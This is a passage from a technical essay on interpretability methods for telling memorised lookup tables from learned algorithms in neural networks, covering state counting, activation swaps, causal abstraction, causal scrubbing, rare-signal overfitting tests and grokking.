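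The model may also explain why the tree comes first. A long sequence passes through the recurrent weights more often than a short one, so each change to those weights moves its hidden state further. Two states that move at different speeds can drift apart before they come together, and in the experiments this happened more often when the two sequences had very different lengths. The model leaves out noise, regularisation and everything that happens between distant states, and van Rossem and Saxe don't claim it covers all of training.

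### How near is near enough?

Two real-valued hidden states almost never coincide exactly, so the number of states counted depends on a tolerance for treating them as the same. Nearly every network looks like a lookup table if the tolerance is zero, and every network has a single state if it is large enough. The parity experiments used a tolerance of 0.01 times the standard deviation of the hidden states.

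A distance cutoff does not sort states into groups by itself. If three states lie at 0, 0.8 and 1.6 on a line and the cutoff is 1, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third. Small gaps can also matter later. If each step of the network enlarged the gap between two states by half, a gap of 0.01 would exceed 1 after 12 steps, but the gap would shrink if each step halved it. The distance between two states doesn't show whether it will grow or shrink, so it helps to run the network from both states on the same long continuations and check whether the outputs keep matching.

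Merrill and Tsilivis derive a safe tolerance for one special case. Some recurrent networks pass each sum through a function that levels off at −1 and 1, and after long training most activations lie close to one of those values. The hidden states then cluster at the corners of a cube in d dimensions. Scale every state and corner to length 1, and suppose that each state is within ε of its corner. Two states belong to the same corner if their cosine similarity is at least 1 − κ and

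$$\sqrt{\kappa}<\sqrt2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}-\varepsilon\right).$$

For 100 units and ε = 0.05, κ must be below 0.005. The corners are at least 0.2 apart in this case, so two states less than 0.1 apart must belong to the same one. In practice, Merrill and Tsilivis chose a very small κ and left any missed merges to the minimising step.

Van Rossem and Saxe had no such structure to use when they counted states in a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96. The transformer's attention matrix records how strongly each position draws on each other position. The number of distinct patterns in this matrix rose and then fell as the network generalised, much like the number of states in the recurrent network. The hidden layer showed no clear merging, and in a similar transformer trained on modular addition, the number of distinct hidden-layer states kept rising. This fits the finding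 that networks can add correctly even when inputs with the same answer have widely scattered hidden states.

However, the transformer counts depend heavily on the distance threshold for merging states. The threshold was 1.25 times the largest distance between states at the start of training, and a much larger or smaller one gave either one state or the maximum number throughout training. A count is more convincing if it stays the same over a wide range of thresholds. Merging also means less in a transformer, because a transformer does not feed its final hidden state back through the same weights to process the next symbol. Two sequences with matching states can therefore still lead to different outputs when the same symbols are added to both.

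### Counting states as inputs get longer

The number of distinct states can also be tracked as inputs get longer. A table of all binary sequences roughly doubles with each extra symbol, whereas a finite automaton eventually reaches no new states. Robinson (2020), in *Progress Extrapolating Algorithmic Learning to Arbitrary Sequence Lengths*, compared two designs this way, after training them on sequences of 8 to 20 symbols and testing them on sequences of 900. One was the Neural GPU, which spreads its working memory across the whole network. The other had a small controller that reads and writes an external memory through a head that moves at most one place at a time, like a Turing machine's.

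Robinson rounded activations to a few evenly spaced values while the network ran, which avoided an arbitrary distance cutoff. He began with two values and added more until the rounded network was at least as accurate on validation data as the original. Two to five values were often enough. Rounding can still separate nearly equal numbers, such as 0.49 and 0.51, but the rounded network computes with the rounded values, so its count of states is exact. For each input length, he added test sequences until no new states appeared.

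On the bracket-checking task, the controller had 76 states at every length tested, and the network was 100% accurate at length 900. The rounded Neural GPU was 99% accurate, and its number of states grew exponentially with length. Robinson suggests that this growth explains the errors, because a network with finite precision eventually runs out of distinct states. He concedes that the number might level off at greater lengths and be unrelated to the errors.

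In Robinson's results for binary addition, the Neural GPU's state count also grew exponentially, yet the rounded version was 100% accurate at length 900, including on sums chosen to carry a digit across many places. So a growing count doesn't mean that a network is about to fail, and it doesn't always mean that the network is storing sequences. Any correct method for checking brackets needs more memory as the nesting gets deeper, and his controller kept a constant count only because he excluded the contents of the external memory. For a string of up to n brackets, the smallest possible number of states is n + 2, one for each depth from 0 to n and one for strings that have already gone wrong. The task therefore requires a linear increase, and only growth well beyond that is suspicious.

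### Testing continuations from the outside

The Myhill–Nerode criterion concerns outputs, so one can apply it without looking at hidden states. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* for models that generate sequences one token (a word or other symbol) at a time. They assume that an automaton determines which continuations are valid, and say that a model accepts a continuation if it gives each token in it a probability above a threshold, here 1%.

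A model can pass nearly every next-token check without tracking the state. One published example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that ignores the board and picks columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. To show that the model treats all boards alike, a test needs a continuation long enough to fill a column on one board but not on another.

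Vafa and colleagues therefore propose two measures. For compression, they take two sequences that lead to the same true state and look for continuations that the model accepts after one but not the other. The pair scores 1 if there are none and 0 if there are any. For distinction, they take sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of true distinguishing continuations that the model also treats as distinguishing, and precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are true ones.

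Three transformers learned from turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. One model learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one from random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Current intersection, from a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
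|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Nearly every turn was legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs. Yet after two routes to the same place, the models usually accepted different continuations. The random-walk model almost never treated different states as the same, but it failed to treat equivalent routes alike in half the cases. This is a more serious fault than the redundant states in the parity network, which were separate inside the network but had the same future outputs, so they would pass the compression test.

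The scores depend on the threshold and on the training data. Training on only the shortest routes doesn't teach a model to give a legal but wasteful turn a probability above 1%, which probably accounts for some of the low recall. But the shortest-route model also handled detours badly. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time with three quarters of its turns replaced.

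Models trained on the board game Othello showed a similar split. One trained on championship games did badly on both measures and one trained on synthetic games did well, although the two had scored about equally on earlier tests. Large language models of the time also did badly on these measures when tested with small seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. These results don't show that the models used lookup tables, since a set of approximate rules could be just as inconsistent.

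*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests the same idea with a probe that repeatedly fits a trained model to small synthetic datasets and examines how it extrapolates from them. If the model has learned a proposed set of states, it should extrapolate to the same prediction for two inputs in the same state.

### One input, several starting states

Equilibrium models need a different comparison. They receive the whole input at every step and apply the same block of weights repeatedly, ideally until the hidden state settles. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) asked whether an input leads to the same final behaviour from any starting state, a property they call path independence. Repeatedly replacing x with (x + 1)/2 has this property because x approaches 1 from any starting value, but repeatedly replacing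 x with x + 1 does not.

To measure it, they run the model on two inputs from the usual starting state and record where each run ends. They then restart each input from the other's end state and compute the cosine similarity between its old and new end states. One of their tasks was again parity, with an output for every position of a binary string. They trained on strings of 32 bits and tested on longer ones:

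| Network and test | Similarity of end states | Accuracy | Accuracy from the worst starting state found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, 64 bits | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0% |
| Path-independent, 64 bits | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |
| Path-dependent, 13 × 13 mazes | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0% |
| Path-independent, 13 × 13 mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

The training mazes were 9 × 9. The link between path independence and accuracy on harder problems is probably causal, because Anil and colleagues also retrained 12 networks to try to change their path independence. Starting half of the training examples from random states, or varying the number of steps, raised both the similarity between end states and the accuracy on harder problems. Penalising agreement between end states lowered both. The hidden state doesn't have to settle, since one highly path-independent network ended in a repeating cycle and still solved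 nearly all the mazes.

Testing for path independence doesn't distinguish lookup tables from algorithms. A network that settled on a stored answer for each training input, whatever its starting state, would pass the test, but the two-state automaton for parity would fail it, since starting in the wrong state reverses all its answers. An equilibrium model can discard its starting state because it receives the whole input at every step, whereas a network that reads one symbol at a time has only its hidden state to carry information about earlier symbols.

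### State tracking in language models

A transformer may or may not have a step-by-step state to look for. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained Pythia and GPT-2 language models to follow three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. The true state is the current order of the objects, so there are 6 states for three objects and 120 for five. An automaton would update the order after each rearrangement.

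Li and colleagues found no evidence that the models did this. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combined those pairs, and so on, doubling the length of the block with each layer. After layer l, the hidden state at each position represents the combined effect of the last 2<sup>l</sup> rearrangements. Other models first computed whether the total number of two-object swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then narrowed down the remaining orders by combining rearrangements in a similar way. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned.

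The evidence came from linear probes at each layer and from replacing hidden states with those from another input. The number of positions from which a probe could read the current order grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected from repeated doubling. In models of the second kind, a probe could read the odd-or-even property in early layers. Li and colleagues stress that a model using either method must show that method's signs, but that the signs alone don't prove the model uses it.

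Comparing hidden states across equivalent sequences would be misleading in the middle layers of such a model. For example, the sequence "swap the first two objects, do nothing, do nothing, swap the first two objects" leaves the objects in their original order, as do four "do nothing" steps, and no continuation distinguishes the two sequences. But after one layer of pairwise combination, the state at the last position represents a swap in the first sequence and no change in the second. The states agree only after the next layer. A mismatch in an early layer reflects how the model divides the computation across layers, not a separate entry for each sequence.

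Both kinds of model were accurate up to roughly the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. In the second kind, the odd-or-even part of the answer stayed correct at greater lengths than the full order did, and Li and colleagues suspect that the remaining step relied on brittle rules or memorised cases. The pairwise method itself has a limit, because seven rounds of doubling cover at most 128 rearrangements. A recurrent network that has learned a finite automaton has no such limit, so failure on very long sequences is much stronger evidence against an algorithm in a recurrent network than in a transformer.

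## What does swapping internal states between inputs add?

When two inputs produce different hidden states, comparing the states does not show whether the difference affects the rest of the network. In the hand-built network D, the states for (0, 2) and (2, 0) are far apart, yet the next layer produces the same logits for both inputs. An experimenter can test whether a difference has an effect by changing a hidden state and watching the output.

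In a state swap, also called an interchange intervention or activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on one input, the donor, and records part of its hidden state. The experimenter then runs the network on another input, the base, replaces the same part of the hidden state with the donor's values, and lets the remaining layers run.

### Why swapping a whole layer proves nothing

Suppose the task is addition modulo 59, the base input is 40 + 30 and the donor input is 5 + 6, so both answers are 11. If the experimenter replaces an entire layer's state in the base run with its state from the donor run, and no connection bypasses that layer, the later layers receive exactly what they would have received from 5 + 6. The network therefore answers 11 if it gets 5 + 6 right. A lookup table with a separate unit for every pair passes this test as easily as an algorithm does, because the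 base input no longer influences the output.

A swap is informative only if it replaces just part of the state, so that the later layers must combine information from the donor input with information from the base input. To choose that part and predict the result, the experimenter needs a hypothesis about what the network computes between input and output.

### Swapping an intermediate sum

A network that adds three digits, a + b + c, might first compute s = a + b and then add c. If so, some part of its hidden state should represent s, and swapping that part between inputs should have predictable effects. The base input in these examples is 2 + 5 + 4, so s is 7 and the answer is 11.

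| Donor | Donor's s | Donor's own answer | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 1 + 8 | 7 | 15 | 11 |
| 3 + 6 + 0 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 + 6 + 2 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

The donor 6 + 1 + 8 has the same s as the base, so the answer should stay at 11. This result alone would be weak evidence, because swapping a part that has no effect on the output would also leave the answer at 11. The donor 3 + 6 + 0 is a stricter test, because the network should now answer 13 (9 + 4), which is the right answer to neither input. The donor 3 + 6 + 2 has the same answer as the base, yet the swap should still change the output. The hypothesis therefore predicts that these two same-answer inputs have different internal states, which part of the states differs, and how swapping that part affects the output.

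A table of whole triples fails this test. Suppose it has 1,000 hidden units, one per triple, and each active unit adds 1 to the score of its triple's answer. The experimenter may choose any set of units to stand for s. With 3 + 6 + 0 as the donor, there are four possible results:

- If the set contains the units for both triples, the swap turns off the base's unit and turns on the donor's, so the network answers 9.
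- If it contains neither, nothing changes and the network answers 11.
- If it contains only the base's unit, no unit is active and every answer scores 0.
- If it contains only the donor's unit, both units are active, and 9 and 11 tie.

13 does not come out ahead in any of these cases. Across all possible bases and donors, swapping no units gives the predicted answer only when the two values of s are equal, which happens 6.7% of the time. Swapping all units gives it only when the two values of c are equal, which happens 10% of the time.

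### Two chained tables pass

Now suppose that a network stores the sums of all pairs of digits in one table with 100 rows. A second table with 190 rows gives the final answer for each combination of c and one of the 19 possible sums (0 to 18). The two tables have 290 rows in total, compared with 1,000 for the table of whole triples.

This network passes every swap of s, even though it looks up every sum instead of adding. With 3 + 6 + 0 as the donor, the second table receives 9 and 4 and returns 13. The network also answers triples that were missing from its training data, as long as it has the two rows they need. The swap test can show that a computation is divided into steps, but not how the network carries out each one. As in Chatterjee's chain of small tables, each step here is a lookup table, but the network as a whole is not.

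The location of the swap also matters. Suppose a table of whole triples has an earlier layer that only copies the three digits. If the experimenter swaps the copies of a and b in that layer, the later layers receive 3, 6 and 4, and the table returns its stored answer of 13. The network passes perfectly because the swap has the same effect as changing the input. A pass is evidence of an intermediate sum only if the swapped part no longer holds a and b separately. Comparing states can help check this, since the states for 2 + 5 and 6 + 1 in that part should then be much closer than the digits alone would make them.

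### Causal abstraction

The general theory behind these tests is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present as a foundation for describing networks by understandable algorithms that simplify them faithfully. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply it to an old philosophical question, namely what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule that sets each variable from others. The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if

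$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention i in some agreed set. L<sub>i</sub> is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the values that all its variables then take. The function τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions. One must therefore get the same result by intervening on the network and translating the outcome as by making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

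One of their examples is an algorithm that takes four bits, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if both checks give the same result. In a small network that does this, one hidden unit holds x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> and another holds x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>, with negative values replaced by 0. Together these units represent the result of the first check. Their values are (0, 0) if the first two bits are equal, (1, 0) if they are 1 and 0, and (0, 1) if they are 0 and 1.

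The last two states both mean "unequal", but they are 1.41 apart, as far apart as two rows in network A's table. The next layer uses only the sum of the two units, so swapping one state for the other doesn't change the output. The swap shows that the states are interchangeable, even though a distance measure would separate them.

Researchers usually sample base and donor inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. This score needs a baseline, since guessing gets 50% on a task with two equally common answers. A score slightly below 100% is ambiguous, because the network might compute most answers and store the rest.

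Not every abstraction reveals a mechanism. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) describes two operations that make a causal graph more abstract. One merges two nodes. The other deletes a node and connects its parents directly to its children, which is allowed if the node does not feed two different nodes. If we merge all the units in each layer of a simple layered network and then delete the hidden layers one by one, a single arrow from input to output remains. The bare input-output mapping is therefore an abstraction of any such network, including one that implements a lookup table. An abstraction can show how the network reaches its answers only through the intermediate variables it keeps.

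### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) tests a whole explanation at once by making every replacement of activations that should not matter if the explanation is right. The experimenter draws the network as a graph of computations and the explanation as a simpler graph, then states which parts correspond. For each part that the explanation treats as important, the procedure takes activations from a random input that matches the original on the variable that part is supposed to compute. It fills the remaining parts with activations from unrelated inputs.

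For 2 + 5 + 4, the procedure might take the part representing s from 6 + 1 + 8 and the part representing c from 0 + 9 + 4. The answer should still be 11. The procedure then works backwards through earlier layers, so it would build the state for s from one input whose first digit is 6 and another whose second digit is 1. In the table of whole triples, these replacements could lead only to the donors' own answers or to no clear answer.

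The score is the share of performance that survives:

$$\text{performance recovered}=\frac{\text{loss with shuffled labels}-\text{loss after scrubbing}}{\text{loss with shuffled labels}-\text{normal loss}}$$

The score is 100% if scrubbing does not increase the network's loss (its error) and 0% if the loss becomes as high as it would be against shuffled labels.

One test used a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The explanation being tested was that two attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, checked that the string started with an opening bracket and had equal numbers of opening and closing ones, while a third checked that the nesting depth never became negative. Adding details of how the first two heads worked gave a score of 88%, adding details for the third gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. A more detailed explanation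 permits more replacements, so it has more ways to fail. The full version combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

The team also studied induction, in which a language model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The simplest explanation of this behaviour recovered 35% of performance. An expanded explanation that included further routes for information, such as matching three consecutive tokens instead of one, recovered 86%.

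A high score is meaningful only if the explanation is specific. If an experimenter proposes only that one whole layer represents the final answer, scrubbing replaces that layer's activations with those from a random input that has the same answer, and a lookup table would score 100%. The method also can't separate two variables that always vary together in the data. Redwood Research warns that a false explanation may pass, for instance when it leaves out a part of the network that normally works against the behaviour.

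In later comments on the post, members of the team were less confident about the method. One regretted having thought the numbers were easy to interpret. Another considered the metric the most reasonable one available, but doubted that researchers would find very faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models. A commenter who applied a version of the method to published explanations of modular arithmetic networks, which are toy models, reported that the explanations held up quite well.

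### A map that can fit any algorithm

So far, the experimenter has had to guess which units represent which variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because a wrong guess can miss a structure that exists. A network may also spread one variable over many units. Distributed alignment search therefore learns the alignment map, the function that matches each variable to the part of the hidden state that represents it.

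The map φ turns a hidden state into an equally long list of new coordinates. The experimenter swaps the coordinates assigned to s, then uses the inverse of φ to turn the list back into a hidden state. Training adjusts φ, but not the network's weights, to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any network fits any algorithm under five assumptions:

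- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible answer is the clear winner for at least one hidden state, whether or not any real input produces that state.
- The network has a separate unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that matches the algorithm's steps, and at least one spare unit per layer.
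- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that insert values computed from real inputs, possibly after earlier swaps. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable for many networks. They prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely keep all information about the input, ignoring rounding error. They accept that other networks may violate the second or third assumption.

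The proof turns the alignment map into a lookup table. Actual inputs produce only countably many hidden states, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the map can give every hidden state its own code number in *each* coordinate. Each coordinate, including the one labelled s, then identifies the whole input.

A swap between two different inputs now creates a combination that no real input produces, such as the code for 3 + 6 + 0 in the coordinate for s and the code for 2 + 5 + 4 everywhere else. The inverse map may therefore send this combination to any unused hidden state. The proof uses one for which the rest of the network outputs 13. The third assumption guarantees that such states exist, and there are always enough to give each combination a different one.

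With three digits there are 1,000 × 1,000 combinations of base and donor, and the map in effect lists a suitable state for each. It can therefore make even the table of whole triples look as if it added a and b first. Checking that swapped states resemble natural ones would not necessarily reveal this, because for the combination above the map could output a state extremely close to the one that 3 + 6 + 4 produces.

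The theorem assumes that no layer loses information, so it does not cover the hand-built network B. A single unit in B holds a + b, and different pairs with the same sum therefore share a state. No map can recover a from that unit, so an algorithm that still needs a at that point cannot fit. States rarely coincide exactly in trained networks, but when they do, they rule out some algorithms under any map.

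In one experiment, a small network received two pairs of lists of numbers and had to decide whether the lists matched in both pairs or in neither. For algorithms that begin by comparing lists, interchange intervention accuracy fell substantially in the third layer when the maps were linear. With flexible non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so where the comparison seemed to happen depended on the choice of map. Even networks with random weights reached over 80%. But for an algorithm that first copies the whole first list, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because even the non-linear map was not powerful enough.

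A second task used the Pythia language models. After a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names, then uses it to choose one. Only the two largest models tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet flexible maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, even though these models cannot do the task. In the largest model, accuracy began to rise only around training step 3,000, while the most flexible map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training.

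### Restricting the map

Allowing only linear maps rules out some false alignments, as the table of whole triples illustrates. Suppose the inputs are 2 + 5 + 4 and 3 + 5 + 5, whose answers are 11 and 13. If the network computed s first, swapping it in either direction should give 12, since 8 + 4 and 7 + 5 are both 12. Under any linear map, the two swapped states have the same sum as the two original states. The table's logits are weighted sums of its hidden units, so each answer's total logit across the two states also stays the same: 1 for 11, 1 for 13 and 0 for 12. For 12 to have the highest logit after both swaps, its total would have to exceed that of 11, so no linear map can make this table pass. This argument fails if further non-linear layers follow the table. Allowing only linear maps could also miss real variables, because networks may store some of them non-linearly.

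Linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They imagine adding a unit g that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. This unit has no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect anything the model does.

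Let g be a coordinate of the hidden state that encodes gender, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n be another coordinate, where the model produces a singular verb if n is negative and a plural verb if n is positive. Suppose n is −1 for both words, since both are singular. A linear map can replace g and n with the coordinates u = g and v = n − g. For "man", u is −1 and v is 0. Swapping in u = 1 from "woman" and converting back gives n = v + u = 1, so the model produces a plural verb. The swap makes it look as if gender controls the verb in the model, but the linear map introduced that connection.

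Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such maps in a real language model, Pythia-1b, without adding a unit. A rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates let the subject's gender control the verb's number. Rotations alone had weaker and less consistent effects, but the team proved that they can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions. In another test, such a map seemed to locate the carried 1 in a language model's two-digit sums, but deleting the two coordinates lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

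That deletion is a useful check because a network should do worse without a variable it needs, but it isn't decisive, since other parts of the network may compensate. Plotting the two coordinates also helps. When the map found a variable the model used, the states for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In the misleading cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

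Makelov and colleagues had raised a narrower version of this problem in 2023. They argued that a swap can combine a direction that varies between inputs but has no effect on the output with one that affects the output but is normally inactive, so the output changes through a route the network does not ordinarily use. Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful representation may partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so a swap involving such directions is not necessarily misleading. Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat Makelov and colleagues' examples as a special case of the problem they describe. They object to linking causally unrelated directions, whether or not either is inactive, which seems to avoid Wu and colleagues' objection. However, their objection still requires some independent reason to believe that the directions are unrelated.

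### Testing the map on new inputs and untrained networks

Another reply is to test whether the alignment map itself has memorised its training data. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that training can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on the task with names, then tested it on texts with names that were not in its training data, and its accuracy was low. If the map had captured how the model represents the order of the names, it should have worked for new names too.

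Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that questions about which maps to allow are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. For the three-digit sums, an experimenter could leave every swap involving 3 + 6 out of the map's training data. A map that only lists combinations would have no entry for these swaps, but one that captures s could still predict their effects, because the training data would include other pairs that sum to 9, such as 4 + 5 and 2 + 7.

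The choice of held-out data matters, however. In the main experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, the flexible maps also succeeded on unseen test examples, even when the networks were untrained. These examples resembled the training examples more closely than texts with entirely new names do. Success on a random sample of unseen swaps is not enough to show that a map has found something the network computes.

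An untrained network of the same design, with random weights, provides another baseline. If a map fits the algorithm to this network as well as to the trained one, its score on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. Linear maps did better against this baseline on the task with names. Their scores rose roughly in step with the largest model's accuracy and approached 100% only late in training. But their scores sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

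To tell a table from an algorithm, a useful baseline would be a network built or trained to store the correct answer to each triple separately. An untrained network is not enough on its own because it has stored no answers, and a network trained on random labels is a less close comparison because its stored answers do not follow the proposed algorithm. The baseline network would be tested with the same kind of map and the same held-out swaps as the network under study. If both scored equally well, the swaps would not have distinguished storing answers from computing them.

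## What do weights and rarely active signals reveal about memorisation?

A state swap tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm, so the experimenter has to propose one first. Memorisation may leave traces that experimenters can look for without proposing an algorithm. For instance, if a network stores each training example separately, it might have parts that each respond to only one example.

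### Signals that single out one example

Chatterjee and Mishchenko (2020), in *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, look for such parts. They imagine that Arthur asks Merlin to build a model from a public dataset. Merlin has seen all the data, so Arthur has no unseen data to test the model on, and Merlin may have given him a lookup table. But Arthur can inspect the model's internal signals.

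Counterfactual simulation starts by translating the model into a logic circuit, in which simple gates combine signals that are each 0 or 1. The most direct circuit for a lookup table has one block per stored example, which outputs 1 only if the input matches that example. Over the whole training set, each block outputs 1 once and 0 every other time.

The experimenter runs every training example through the circuit and counts how often each signal takes each value. A value is *l*-rare if the signal takes it on at most *l* examples. In a second run, the experimenter flips every rare value before it reaches the next gate and measures how far training accuracy falls. The second run is needed because some rare values have no effect on the output. In the lookup table, flipping the 1-rare values hides every match, so the circuit gives every example the same default answer and accuracy falls to chance.

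Chatterjee and Mishchenko trained three networks of the same design on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and translated each into a circuit with tens of millions of gates.

| Training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Fall in training accuracy at *l* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 2 passes | 97% | 97% | 1.4 points |
| True labels, 100 passes | 99.90% | 98.24% | 20 points |
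| Random labels, 300 passes | 91.27% | 9.73% | 45 points |

The falls in accuracy follow the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new images. They don't follow accuracy on new images itself, since the network trained for 100 passes did better on new digits than the one trained for two. Flipping signals at random did not make the 100-pass network's accuracy fall faster than the two-pass network's, so targeting rare values matters.

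In the random-label network, 54,094 of the 60,000 images had no 1-rare value anywhere in the circuit, whereas a direct lookup table would have one for every image. The network got about 5,200 training images wrong, so it must have learned at least 48,000 random labels without a signal unique to the image. Chatterjee and Mishchenko conclude that training finds patterns that several examples share, even when the labels are random, rather than memorising by "brute force". The count rules out a table with a separate signal for each row, but not storage spread over many signals, because a combination of common values can still be unique to one image.

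They also trained networks for different lengths of time on digit images, exactly half of which had random labels. As *l* increased, the networks that had trained longer lost accuracy faster, and all the accuracy curves crossed at about 50%. When a third of the labels were random, the curves crossed near two thirds. This is probably because the correctly labelled images involve fewer rare values, so the flips destroy the memorised labels first.

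### How to hide a table from the test

The result depends on the circuit as well as the function it computes. Suppose a function of three bits, a, b and c, returns a. A single wire can compute it, and no value on that wire is 1-rare, so this circuit passes. Another circuit could use four detectors, one for each combination of b and c when a is 1, and return 1 if any of them fires. Each detector fires for only one of the eight possible inputs, so counterfactual simulation turns them all off, and the circuit fails because it always returns 0.

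In the digit experiment, changing the multiplier design or the permitted gates shifted the accuracy curves but not the order of the three networks. Comparisons between different kinds of model were less reliable. A random forest (a collection of decision trees) trained on random labels lost accuracy more slowly than the neural network trained for two passes on true labels, even though the forest did no better than chance on new digits.

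A dishonest Merlin could exploit this to hide a table that lists whether each three-bit input has an odd number of ones. He could store the eight answers in four pairs and use the third bit to select one answer from each pair. The second bit then selects two of those four answers, and the first bit selects the final one. Every selector runs on every input, even when a later selector discards its result. Each selector outputs 1 for exactly four of the eight inputs, so no output is rare, even though the circuit stores a separate answer for every input.

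A large fall is therefore suspicious when the experimenter controls the translation into a circuit, but a small fall doesn't prove that a model contains no table. Chatterjee and Mishchenko suggest tracking how rare a signal's whole history is as it passes through the circuit, which worked better in preliminary tests on random forests. They leave open whether any method of this kind can withstand deliberate deception.

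### The weight cost of memorising

Harwood's size bound relies on a lookup table needing more bits for every new entry. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on new inputs, with a similar argument about the size of a network's weights.

They measure the weights by their norm P, the square root of the sum of their squares. Training minimises

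$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{error}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}P^2 ,$$

where α sets the strength of weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Once a network gets every training example right, scaling up all its logits always lowers the first term, because the answers become more confident. But larger logits require larger weights, which raise the second term. Suppose the network contains two circuits, meaning internal mechanisms that turn inputs into logits, and that one memorises while the other follows a general rule. Training then favours whichever circuit produces larger logits from the same norm. Varma and colleagues call this circuit the more efficient one.

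Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorises first, then training gradually strengthens the general circuit and weakens the memorising one, and accuracy on new inputs rises. Varma and colleagues simulated this by training the strengths of two ready-made circuits. Generalisation came late only when both conditions held. If the general circuit was less efficient, it never grew, and if the two were equally quick to learn, there was no delay. For simplicity, both circuits were lookup tables, one of which contained the right answers to the new inputs. The simulation therefore shows that the two conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that a real algorithm meets them.

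To see why an algorithm might be more efficient, consider adding one example to a training set of D examples. A general circuit already gets it right, so its weights can stay as they are. A memorising circuit usually gets it wrong and must store it, which takes more weight. For logits of a given size, the memorising norm P<sub>mem</sub>(D) therefore grows with D while the general norm P<sub>gen</sub> stays constant. With only a handful of examples, memorising should be cheaper. The two costs cross at the critical dataset size, where

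$$P_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}})=P_{\text{gen}} .$$

Varma and colleagues give no formula for P<sub>mem</sub>(D), but a simple case shows how it can cross P<sub>gen</sub>. Suppose each stored example has its own weights, whose squares add up to s, and the squares of the general circuit's weights add up to G. Then P<sub>mem</sub>² is sD and P<sub>gen</sub>² is G. They are equal when D is G/s, so that is D<sub>crit</sub>. If s is 2 and G is 3,000, memorising fewer than 1,500 examples takes a smaller sum of squared weights than the general circuit does.

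The strength of weight decay does not affect this result. Weaker decay allows larger logits, but if both circuits have the same number of ReLU layers and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by c scales their logits by the same factor. Both s and G are also multiplied by c², so G/s does not change.

### Making a network forget an algorithm

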